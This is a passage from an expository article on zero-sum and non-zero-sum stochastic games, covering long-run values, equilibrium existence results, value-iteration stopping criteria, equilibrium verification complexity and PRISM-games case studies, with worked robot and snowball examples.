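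- Player 2 picks tails. With probability 1/(s + 1)² the game locks at 0, and otherwise the score rises to s + 1, from which the worth is at least (s + 1)/(2(s + 2)).

Both averages come to exactly s/(2(s + 1)). Open days also earn about 1/2 each, because the score can't go below 0 while the game is open. So during k open days player 2 has picked tails at least (k − M)/2 times, and player 1 has won a point each time. Over T days player 1 therefore averages at least M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T). With M = 49 this is 0.49 − 24.5/T, or at least 0.48 from day 2,450 onwards. A larger M brings the guarantee closer to 1/2 but takes longer, and no strategy guarantees exactly 1/2.

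### Every zero-sum game has a long-run value

The same idea works far beyond the Big Match. According to *Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982), it was an open question for many years whether zero-sum stochastic games always have a value when players care about the long-run average, and only special cases had been settled, such as games where one player moves at a time. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has one. For every ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that secures the value to within ε in the infinite game and in every sufficiently long finite game, so the player doesn't need to know the horizon. A value with this property is called the uniform value.

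The strategy uses discounted games, where stationary strategies are optimal. Let λ be 1 minus the discount factor, so that a small λ means a patient player. In Renault's account, the player uses the optimal stationary strategy for some rate λ at each step, lowering λ after good payoffs and raising it after poor ones. The Big Match strategy does this through the score s. The optimal probability of guessing heads in the discounted game is λ/(1 + λ), which equals 1/(s + 1)² when λ = 1/(s(s + 2)), and this λ falls as the score rises.

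The method works only if the discounted values do not vary too much as λ changes. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg showed in 1976 that near λ = 0 each value is a power series in some root of λ. The values therefore converge as λ shrinks, and the average values of the n-step games converge to the same limit. The convergence can be slow. One of Renault's small games has the value 1/(1 + √λ), which is 0.909 at λ = 0.01 and reaches 0.99 only near λ = 0.0001.

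In zero-sum games, value iteration therefore still finds the correct value once we divide the total by n, but it doesn't find a strategy that achieves this value in the infinite game. This difficulty doesn't arise with a single decision maker. Blackwell proved in 1962 that, in this case, one stationary strategy is optimal for every λ close enough to 0.

### Why arriving needs less memory

In a game with the same first move as the Big Match but a much better outcome, player 1 hides behind a wall and wants to run home, and player 2 has one snowball. If player 1 runs while player 2 throws, player 1 loses. If player 1 runs while player 2 waits, or hides while player 2 throws, player 1 gets home. If player 1 hides and player 2 waits, they face the same choices again.

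Value iteration gives player 1 a probability of winning of 1/2 with one step left, 2/3 with two and n/(n + 1) with n. With n steps left, player 1 should run with probability 1/(n + 1). Suppose player 1 runs with this same probability at every step of the infinite game. If player 2 throws at some step, player 1 is hiding with probability n/(n + 1) and wins. If player 2 never throws, player 1 eventually runs home. Repeating the choice therefore guarantees n/(n + 1), as the optimal plan does in the n-step game, even though the infinite game violates the stopping condition because the players can hide and wait for ever.

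Unlike in the Big Match, an unfinished day here gives a payoff of zero. In the Big Match, player 2 gives player 1 a point on each open day to tempt player 1 into a fatal guess. These points vanish from the long-run average. Hugh Everett studied games whose payoff is zero until play reaches a state it can't leave, and proved that they have a value and that stationary strategies get within any ε of it. Vieille's *Two-Player Stochastic Games I* lists this among the early results on undiscounted games.

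By Everett's theorem, a good stationary strategy exists, but the last round of value iteration does not always give one. Suppose a robot can go to its goal or wait. In round 1 of value iteration, going is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. In round 2 both are worth 1, because the robot could wait now and go in the next step. If a program breaks this tie in favour of waiting and repeats that choice at every step, the robot never reaches its goal.

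The value of the snowball game is 1, but no strategy guarantees that player 1 wins with probability 1. A strategy that never runs doesn't win if player 2 never throws, and a strategy that runs at some step loses with positive probability if player 2 throws at that step. The game therefore has no exact equilibrium.

### Truncated equilibria that miss every long-run equilibrium

In zero-sum games, the values of the truncated games converge to the value of the infinite game. Sorin (1986), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game*, found that this can fail when the players' interests are only partly opposed. His game is the Big Match with player 1's payoffs unchanged and separate payoffs for player 2. Player 2 gets 1 on any day when player 1 wrongly guesses tails, and 2 every day starting on the day player 1 wrongly guesses heads.

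Sorin proved that every truncated game has only one pair of equilibrium payoffs, 1/2 per day for player 1 and 2/3 per day for player 2. The same is true of the discounted game for every discount factor. In equilibrium, on the first day of an n-day game, player 1 guesses heads with probability 1/(2n + 1) and player 2 tosses a fair coin.

When payoffs are long-run averages, the infinite game has different equilibria. Their payoffs are all the pairs (a, 2(1 − a)) with a between 1/2 and 2/3, from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3). The pair (1/2, 2/3) is not among them. Each of these equilibria gives at least one player more than the truncated games do and neither player less.

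On each day the game stays open, the players' payoffs add up to 1. Player 1 can secure 1/2 and player 2 can secure 2/3, a total of 7/6. If the game had a real chance of staying open for ever, one of them would eventually get less than they could secure and would deviate. In a long-run equilibrium, the probability that player 1 eventually guesses heads must therefore be close to 1. If player 2 picks heads with probability a, the locked game pays (a, 2(1 − a)) on average, and the values of a are limited by what each player can secure.

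In most plays of the truncated equilibrium, player 1 also guesses heads eventually, but takes a large share of the game to do so. Player 2 gets 1/2 on average on an open day and 1 on a locked day, so an overall average of 2/3 means that two thirds of the days are open on average, whether the game lasts ten days or ten million. In the infinite game, the open days are few compared with the days that follow, so they don't affect the long-run average payoff.

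Repeating the first move of the truncated equilibrium doesn't work either. If player 1 guesses heads with the same small probability every day, player 2 can always pick tails, wait for the wrong guess and then collect 2 a day. If player 2 tossed a fair coin instead, they would get only 1 a day on average.

Sorin's long-run equilibria are ε-equilibria of every long enough truncated game, like the trigger strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. A program that solves the truncated game exactly finds only the payoffs (1/2, 2/3), because no others are possible in equilibrium. A finer equilibrium concept therefore can't make the truncated games' equilibrium payoffs match those of the infinite game.

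### From two players to three

Sorin's example left open whether long-run equilibria always exist. Vieille proved in 2000 that they do for two players with finitely many states and actions. For every ε > 0, there is a strategy profile whose average payoffs stay within ε of fixed numbers in all sufficiently long games, and no player can gain more than about ε by deviating from it. The same profile has these properties in the discounted game for all discount factors close enough to 1.

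The players follow a simple plan and monitor each other. Because the plan involves randomising, one unusual move doesn't prove a deviation, so each player checks whether the other's choices have roughly the right frequencies over a long stretch. If the other fails the test, the player switches to a strategy that holds the other's payoff down. Mertens and Neyman's theorem provides that punishment. Vieille's first paper reduces the problem to games with payoffs only in states that play can't leave, and the second solves those games. Vieille's theorem guarantees an ε-equilibrium from the start of play, but a player might not want to carry out the punishment.

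With three players, even simple games may have no stationary near-equilibrium. János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze described such a game in *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997). Each day, three players simultaneously choose to continue or quit. If all three continue, they get nothing that day and play again the next. If anyone quits, play stops and the players receive the following amounts every day from then on.

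| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each player would like the player before them in the circle to quit. If nobody ever quits, any player can gain 1 by quitting. If each player quits with the same positive probability p every day, quitting today gives a player 1 − p, while never quitting gives (3 − 2p)/(2 − p), which is at least 1. Each player would therefore rather never quit. Unequal probabilities don't give an equilibrium either, and the game has no stationary ε-equilibrium when ε is small.

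The players can solve the problem by taking turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 on day 1 while the others continue, player 2 does the same on day 2 and player 3 on day 3, and then the cycle repeats. The expected payoffs from day 1 on are (1, 2, 1). Player 1 gets 1 by either quitting or continuing, and so is willing to randomize. Player 2 would get 1/2 instead of 2 by quitting that day, and player 3 gets 1 whether quitting or continuing. All equilibria of the game are cyclic in this sense. Cycles also appeared under discounting, but discounted games always have a stationary equilibrium too.

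### A threat that costs too much to carry out

Subgame-perfect near-equilibria can fail to exist even when the players move one at a time and nothing is random. *Non-existence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in perfect information games with infinite horizon* (Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues, 2014) starts from a game that does have such a near-equilibrium. Alice and Bob take turns to stop or continue. If Alice stops, Alice gets −1 and Bob gets 2. If Bob stops, Alice gets −2 and Bob gets 1. If nobody ever stops, both get 0.

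Alice would like the game to go on forever, and Bob would like her to stop. There is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in which Alice always stops and Bob stops with probability ε at each of his turns. If Alice kept continuing, Bob would eventually stop, so she does better by stopping at once and getting −1. Bob's threat lowers his expected payoff by only ε at any given turn, because he carries it out with probability ε and loses 1 when he does.

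In the second game, the player with the move chooses who moves next. If Alice always has the move from some point on, she gets −1 and Bob gets 2. If Bob always has it from some point on, Alice gets −2 and he gets 1. If the move keeps changing hands forever, both get 0. In this game, Bob can punish Alice only by keeping the move forever, so keeping it with a small probability at each turn does not punish her.

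Flesch and colleagues prove that this game has no subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/7. Suppose there were one.

1. Bob can secure 1 at any point by keeping the move for ever, and Alice can secure −1 in the same way.
2. If Alice were almost certain never to keep the move for good, Bob would get his 1 only by keeping it himself. Alice would then get nearly −2, and she would do better by keeping the move. So she must always have some chance of keeping it, and play settles on one of the two players with probability 1.
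3. Alice gets nearly −1 or better, so the outcome must almost always be (−1, 2), and Bob can expect nearly 2.
4. Bob therefore almost never keeps the move for good, whatever has happened. If he had any chance of doing so, there would be some point after which he was nearly certain to. So the chance must be 0.
5. Alice can then hand the move to Bob every time, knowing that he will give it back, and get 0 instead of −1. This contradicts step 2.

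The game does have an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If Alice moves first, she always keeps the move because Bob would keep it for ever if she passed it to him. Bob's threat is empty, like the incumbent's in the entry game.

The result doesn't apply directly to finite models like the robots' grid. The first game is equivalent to a stochastic game with finitely many states and long-run averages, but Flesch and colleagues show that the second is not, because the average would fluctuate for ever on some plays. The payoffs in the second game are also discontinuous at every play. Flesch and Predtetchinski's existence theorem allows discontinuities only within a countable union of discrete sets of plays. They show that for any other set of plays, some game with payoffs discontinuous only within that set has no subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium.

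### What nobody has settled

Whether Vieille's theorem extends to any number of players is one of the main open problems in game theory, according to *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025). In 1999, Eilon Solan proved that it holds for three players when play can leave only one of the game's states, as in the quitting game above, but no one has yet extended his result to games with several such states. The 2025 paper extends the theorem to a new class of games with one such state and any number of players. In these games, players earn a payoff only after play leaves that state, and the proof requires conditions on which joint actions can make play leave. The main condition is easy to check for a given game.

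A second question, still open as of May 2026, is whether an exact Nash equilibrium, or an exact subgame-perfect one, always exists when each player wants to reach a target and there is no deadline. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, by Senthil Rajasekaran and Moshe Vardi, describes the question's history. A 2004 paper claimed to give a two-player game of this kind with no Nash equilibrium, but a 2014 paper found a flaw in the example.

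The snowball game doesn't answer the question, because player 2's goal there is to keep player 1 from ever getting home rather than to reach a particular state. If player 2 instead wants to reach the state in which the snowball hits, the game has an exact equilibrium in which player 1 always hides and player 2 throws. Neither can do better, since player 1 gets home with certainty and player 2 can't hit a player who is hiding.

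## Checking a computed strategy profile against the full game

An engineer can test a given strategy profile directly, without a general theorem. If every player but one keeps to a fixed stationary strategy, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process, because the others' moves act like chance moves. Standard methods solve this process exactly.

1. Compute every player's payoff from every state when all of them follow the profile. This takes a system of linear equations.
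2. For each player in turn, hold the others' strategies fixed and compute the highest payoff that this player could get from every state.
3. Subtract the payoffs in step 1 from those in step 2 and record the largest difference over all players and states.

The result is the smallest ε for which the profile is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium of the infinite game. The test works equally well whether the profile came from value iteration or a guess. The test covers every deviation because a single decision maker with discounted rewards can do no better with a complicated strategy than with a deterministic stationary one.

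The two robots at the doorway have the same chances of getting through as before (0.9 for a robot that goes alone, 0.2 each if both go), with no deadline and a discount factor of 0.9. A robot earns 1 when it gets through. Once one robot is through, the other keeps trying, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.989. If both robots always go, each gets V = 0.2 + 0.9(0.2 × 0.989 + 0.6V), so V ≈ 0.8218. If robot 1 instead waits until robot 2 is through, it gets 0.8803. No other plan does better, so ε is 0.8803 − 0.8218 = 0.0585. If robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits, neither can gain by changing its plan, so ε is 0.

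A one-step check would have understated ε for the first profile, because waiting once and then going as before gains only 0.0533. The one-deviation principle lets us test whether ε is zero, but not measure how large it is. If no single change gains more than g, a longer deviation can still gain up to g/(1 − γ), which is 0.53 here.

On the 81-state grid, each robot's decision problem has 81 unknowns. The test doesn't solve any stage games, so it avoids the part of computing the profile that takes the most computation. It can't show that an equilibrium is a good one, though. For example, playing D for ever in the repeated prisoner's dilemma passes with ε = 0. In a zero-sum game, the test also bounds the game's value. The payoff that player 1's strategy guarantees is a lower bound, and the most player 1 can get against player 2's strategy is an upper bound.

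### Strategies with a clock or a memory

If the other players' strategies use a clock or a memory, the best reply depends on these too, so the decision problem's states must include them. A cyclic profile of length five on the small grid gives 81 × 5 = 405 combined states. A 100-step plan gives 8,100, plus the states needed for the players' behavior from step 101 onwards, which the engineer has to specify before anyone can test the plan in the infinite game. When players have separate memories, the numbers of memory states multiply, so ten players with four memory states each have 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, for every state of the game.

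The trigger strategy in the prisoner's dilemma needs only one bit of memory, to record whether anyone has played D. The earlier comparison of 40 with 32 covers the case where nobody has. Once someone has played D, playing D is worth 30 and switching to C once is worth 27, so the profile passes the check in both states.

Subgame perfection requires the test at every combination of state, clock and memory that some history can produce, including those reached only by deviating, while Nash equilibrium requires it only at the start. The deviating player must also be able to work out the other players' memory from the history. If a player updates its memory by a secret coin toss, the others know only the probability of each memory state, so the decision problem has hidden information. Rajasekaran and Vardi, in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, leave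 this case to future work.

### Why a small last change proves nothing

Many programs stop value iteration when a round barely changes the values, and don't test the result. The reported value can then be far off, as in the earlier example of the robot that arrives with probability 0.001 per step, but the strategy may still be good.

Suppose a robot can either jump a gap or search for a way around it. Jumping gets the robot to its goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise destroys it. Each step of searching gets the robot to its goal with probability one in ten million, destroys it with the same probability, and otherwise changes nothing. A robot that searches until it succeeds or is destroyed reaches its goal with probability 1/2, since the two outcomes are equally likely.

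In round 1 of value iteration, jumping is better and the value is 0.3. In round 2, searching once and then jumping is worth 0.30000004. A program that tolerates a change of one part in a million stops here and reports 0.3, although the true value is 0.5. The strategy it returns is still optimal, because the choice in the last round is to search. In the passing game, however, the same stopping rule could return a strategy that gives both players nothing. A small change in the last round therefore doesn't guarantee that either the value or the strategy is right. The direct test computes the payoff of the returned strategy itself, which here is 1/2, with an ε of 0.

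Discounted games are the exception, because the earlier bound limits a deviator's gain to 2γc/(1 − γ), where c is the largest last change. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) proves this bound for zero-sum games and any starting list of values, whichever algorithm produced it. With a discount factor of 0.999, the largest last change must be at most 0.000005 for the bound to guarantee an ε of 0.01.

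This check is useful even for algorithms that come with a proof. In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski published a fast method for zero-sum games with a proof that it converges, but Badger and colleagues found small games in which it loops forever and showed that it can stop at an arbitrarily bad strategy. Their replacement adds a correction step and provably converges. It was several orders of magnitude faster than the other convergent methods they tried.

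### Bounds from both sides

Without discounting, a program can also get a reliable stopping rule by running value iteration twice, once from values that are certainly too low and once from values that are certainly too high. In a zero-sum game the true value stays between the two results, so the program can stop when they are within ε of each other. In a version of the gap problem where the robot can only search, this takes about 23 million rounds for ε = 0.01.

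But the upper bound may get stuck above the value. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, show this with a variant of the snowball game in which player 1 may slip. If player 1 runs while player 2 waits, player 1 gets home, stays in place or loses, each with probability 1/3. Everything else is as before, and the value is 1/2. They compare this variant with one that swaps the results of a throw, so that running beats a throw and hiding loses to it.

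| Round | Slipping game, lower bound | Slipping game, upper bound | Swapped game, lower bound | Swapped game, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.643 |
| 3 | 0.413 | 1 | 0.481 | 0.587 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(For the swapped game, Grobelna and colleagues print upper bounds of 0.667, 0.556 and 0.519, which are the values if player 1 always runs. Player 1 can do better by mixing, and the limit is the same.)

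In the slipping game, an upper bound of 1 makes hiding look perfect, because player 1 gets home if player 2 throws and otherwise stays in a position supposedly worth 1. If staying is worth v, the next round gives (v + 1)/(4 − 2v), which equals v when v is 1/2 or 1. Repeating this calculation raises the lower bound toward 1/2, but the upper bound starts at 1 and stays there.

The problem comes from end components, which are sets of states in which the players could together keep play for ever. Grobelna and colleagues prove that the upper bounds converge if no end component leaves the result undetermined. Zero-sum games that satisfy the stopping condition for reaching a target therefore need only the simple rule with two bounds. For other games, they add a step that lowers the upper bound inside each problematic end component to a level justified by what a player could get by leaving it. The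 players can also stay for ever in the swapped game, but it doesn't need this step, because player 1's best mixture includes running, so play eventually leaves whatever player 2 does.

This step was difficult to get right. Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar (2019) proposed a rule with two bounds in *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games*. Grobelna and colleagues, who also include Křetínský, present their rule as the first valid one. They describe an earlier rule that could return an upper bound below the true value and another that failed to converge in games with end components. With their rule, value iteration can still take a number of rounds doubly exponential in the number of states in the worst case.

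There appears to be no comparable rule for games in which each player has their own goal. Such a game has no single value to bound from above and below, and raising the entries of a stage game can lower its equilibrium payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, if playing D against C paid 3.5 instead of 5, both players choosing C would be an equilibrium worth 4 each. Raising that payoff back to 5 leaves only the equilibrium worth 3, so values that start too low need not stay too low.

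Two-sided bounds are still useful within the direct test, because each best-reply problem has a single decision maker and known methods can remove the end components when the goal is to reach a target. The program subtracts a lower bound on the profile's payoff from an upper bound on what a deviator could get. The largest difference is a valid upper bound on ε, even if neither calculation is exact.

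### Checking can be as hard as solving

The direct test takes little computation when the input lists the game and the strategies state by state. Often the input is instead a short description of a much larger game or set of strategies, and Rajasekaran and Vardi study how hard checking becomes in that case.

In the model, several players move through finitely many states for F steps, and each wants to visit a state from their own goal set in that time. At most a fixed number b of players choose an action in any one state. Without this limit, the transition table alone would be exponentially large in the number of players, since 20 players with two actions each have over a million joint actions. Each strategy is a finite machine that reads the states as they occur, updates its memory deterministically and returns probabilities for the actions.

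The horizon F is written in binary, so a horizon of a million steps takes only 20 digits, and each further digit doubles the horizon. Backward induction goes through every step, so its running time is exponential in the length of the description. It therefore computes a subgame-perfect equilibrium in EXPTIME, the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME, but no one knows whether the two classes are equal.

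Rajasekaran and Vardi prove that checking whether a given profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE. Checking whether it is a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is in EXPTIME and at least as hard as every other problem there, so no polynomial-time method can exist for it. In the worst case, checking a Nash equilibrium is therefore as hard as computing a subgame-perfect one, while checking subgame perfection may be easier, even though it is the more demanding property.

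The reason is the one-deviation principle, which allows a program to look for a single action whose change helps, as follows.

1. Guess a player and a point, which consists of a game state, the players' memories and a step number. Confirm that some history leads there by walking forward from the start, storing only the current point and the next one.
2. Compute the player's probability of reaching the goal from that point under the profile.
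3. Guess a different action at that point and compute the probability again.
4. Compare the two probabilities digit by digit.

The program can replace the guesses with a systematic search without using much more memory. The probabilities in steps 2 and 3 come from an exponentially large system of linear equations, which has exactly one solution because the step number always increases and no point can recur. A known parallel method for solving linear equations can be converted into one that uses very little memory, as long as the program recomputes each coefficient when needed instead of storing them all. The probabilities may have exponentially many digits, but the program only has to store the position of the digit it is comparing.

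A deviation shows that a profile is not a Nash equilibrium only if it raises a player's payoff from the start of the game, which may require many changes at once. Suppose a player can stop and get 0.5, or continue and get 1 for pressing the correct one of two buttons ten times in a row and 0 otherwise. Under the profile, the player stops immediately and would press the wrong button if play ever continued. Changing only the first action lowers the payoff from 0.5 to 0. After nine correct presses, however, correcting the tenth raises the payoff from 0 to 1, so the profile is not subgame perfect. Showing that it is not a Nash equilibrium requires a plan with eleven changes, and in a game with an exponentially long horizon, such a plan may also be exponentially long.

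The hardness proof uses the same kind of choice. Rajasekaran and Vardi start from a computation on a tape with n cells. At some steps a chooser picks the branch, and at others every branch must succeed. Each of n players stores one cell of the tape in memory, and coin tosses pick the branch at the steps where all must succeed. Another player makes the chooser's decisions, but can also decline to start the computation and take a fixed probability of success of 1 − 0.25^(F − 1). If this player can make the computation succeed whatever the coin tosses, starting it gives a probability of 1. Otherwise starting it gives at most 1 − 0.5^(F − 1), which is less than the fixed probability. The profile in which the player declines is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the computation fails, so a program that checks Nash equilibria can decide every computation of this type.

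Both results are about exact equilibria, and rounding alone can make an equilibrium inexact. The model allows only probabilities with a fixed number of binary digits, which excludes the 1/3 of rock-paper-scissors. If a player uses 0.333, 0.333 and 0.334 instead, the opponent can gain 0.001 by always playing whatever beats the third option. An exact check would reject this profile, whereas the direct test would report ε = 0.001. When ε is positive, searching for a single improving action is not enough, because a hundred changes that each gain 0.001 may together gain 0.1. Rajasekaran and Vardi also leave open whether checking subgame perfection remains easier when the game has no last step.

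### The PRISM-games case studies

*Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, by the developers of PRISM-games (conference version 2019), guarantees only ε-equilibria for goals without a deadline. It reports that every profile the tool produced in the case studies was an exact Nash equilibrium, but doesn't explain how this was checked.

They used four models and treated each as a game between two players or coalitions.

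| Case study | What each side wants | Step limit in the goal | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha | to send its packets over a shared channel | none | 17,057 to 2,308,349 |
| Power control | the best phone signal until its battery is empty | none | 2,346 to 32,812 |
| Robot coordination | to reach the opposite corner of a grid | yes | 9,802 to 389,377 |
| Medium access control | as many successful transmissions as possible | yes | 441 to 25,921 |

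The main purpose of the experiments was to compare equilibria with zero-sum strategies. For the zero-sum strategies, one side played the strategy with the best worst-case result, and the other side then got either the best or the worst result it could for itself. Under the equilibrium strategies, at least one side always did better, and in all but one case study neither side did worse. The robot case study shows where the gain comes from. If the robots have just enough time to cross the grid along the diagonal, both do so and risk a crash in the middle when the grid has an odd width. With a little more time, one takes a longer route.

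All the profiles were exact, but this is weak evidence about value iteration in general. For the two models with a step limit, the tool uses backward induction, which is exact. In Aloha, the goal is to send the packets before a time D, and the model's state includes the time. Nothing can change after D slots, so value iteration solves the whole game within a fixed number of rounds. The same applies to power control if every step uses some of the battery. In the version of the robots' game without a step limit, both robots arrive with probability 1 on grids of at least four by four, and neither can improve on that.

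The largest Aloha model also contains little strategic interaction. It has 2,308,349 states and 2,385,537 joint choices, so the players have only one joint action in at least 96% of its states. A harder test would use games in which play can return to an earlier state, as in the two-state game on which the tool's convergence theorem fails. Reviewers found a flaw in an earlier version of the correctness proof in the PRISM-games paper, according to its acknowledgements.

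### When the probabilities are uncertain

The test so far assumes that the engineer knows the transition probabilities, but in practice they often come from limited data. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to models that give an interval for each probability. The paper defines a robust ε-equilibrium as a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, for any transition probabilities within the intervals.

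Suppose that when both robots go at the doorway, each gets through with the same probability, which we know only to be between 0.15 and 0.3. If robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits, robot 2 gets 0.880. If robot 2 went as well, it would get 0.822 at a probability of 0.2 and 0.886 at 0.3. So the profile in which robot 2 waits, which is an exact equilibrium at 0.2, is a robust ε-equilibrium over the whole range only if ε is at least about 0.006.

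An exact robust equilibrium may not exist, even when every game within the intervals has an equilibrium. Suppose one player chooses between a certain payoff of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The gamble is better at 0.6 and worse at 0.4, so no strategy is best across the whole interval. If the player decides by tossing a fair coin, they could gain 0.05 at either end by switching to the better option, and no other strategy has a smaller maximum gain from switching.

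He and Parker test a profile in the same way as before, except that the deviating player also chooses the probabilities. For each player they build a decision process whose value is the largest gain from any deviation under any permitted probabilities. It is enough to check deterministic deviations, because the gain from a randomised deviation is an average of the gains from deterministic ones. If the value is at most ε for every player, the profile is a robust ε-equilibrium.

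To find candidates, the algorithm adds "nature" as an extra player that picks the probabilities. In a zero-sum game, nature has the same objective as player 2, so value iteration can solve the game as an ordinary zero-sum game, with a small extra minimisation for each joint action. When the players have separate goals, nature instead minimises the sum of their payoffs. An equilibrium of this three-player game may not be robust, because the probabilities that minimise the sum need not be the ones that make a deviation most profitable. The algorithm therefore has to filter the candidates at each state in every round.

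In their experiments, solving zero-sum games with interval probabilities took about as long as solving games with known probabilities. For games with separate goals, they assume a version of the stopping condition. This condition doesn't prevent ordinary value iteration from cycling, so it is still worth running the deviation test again on the finished profile. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (September 2026) continues this work with games whose probabilities have to be learned.
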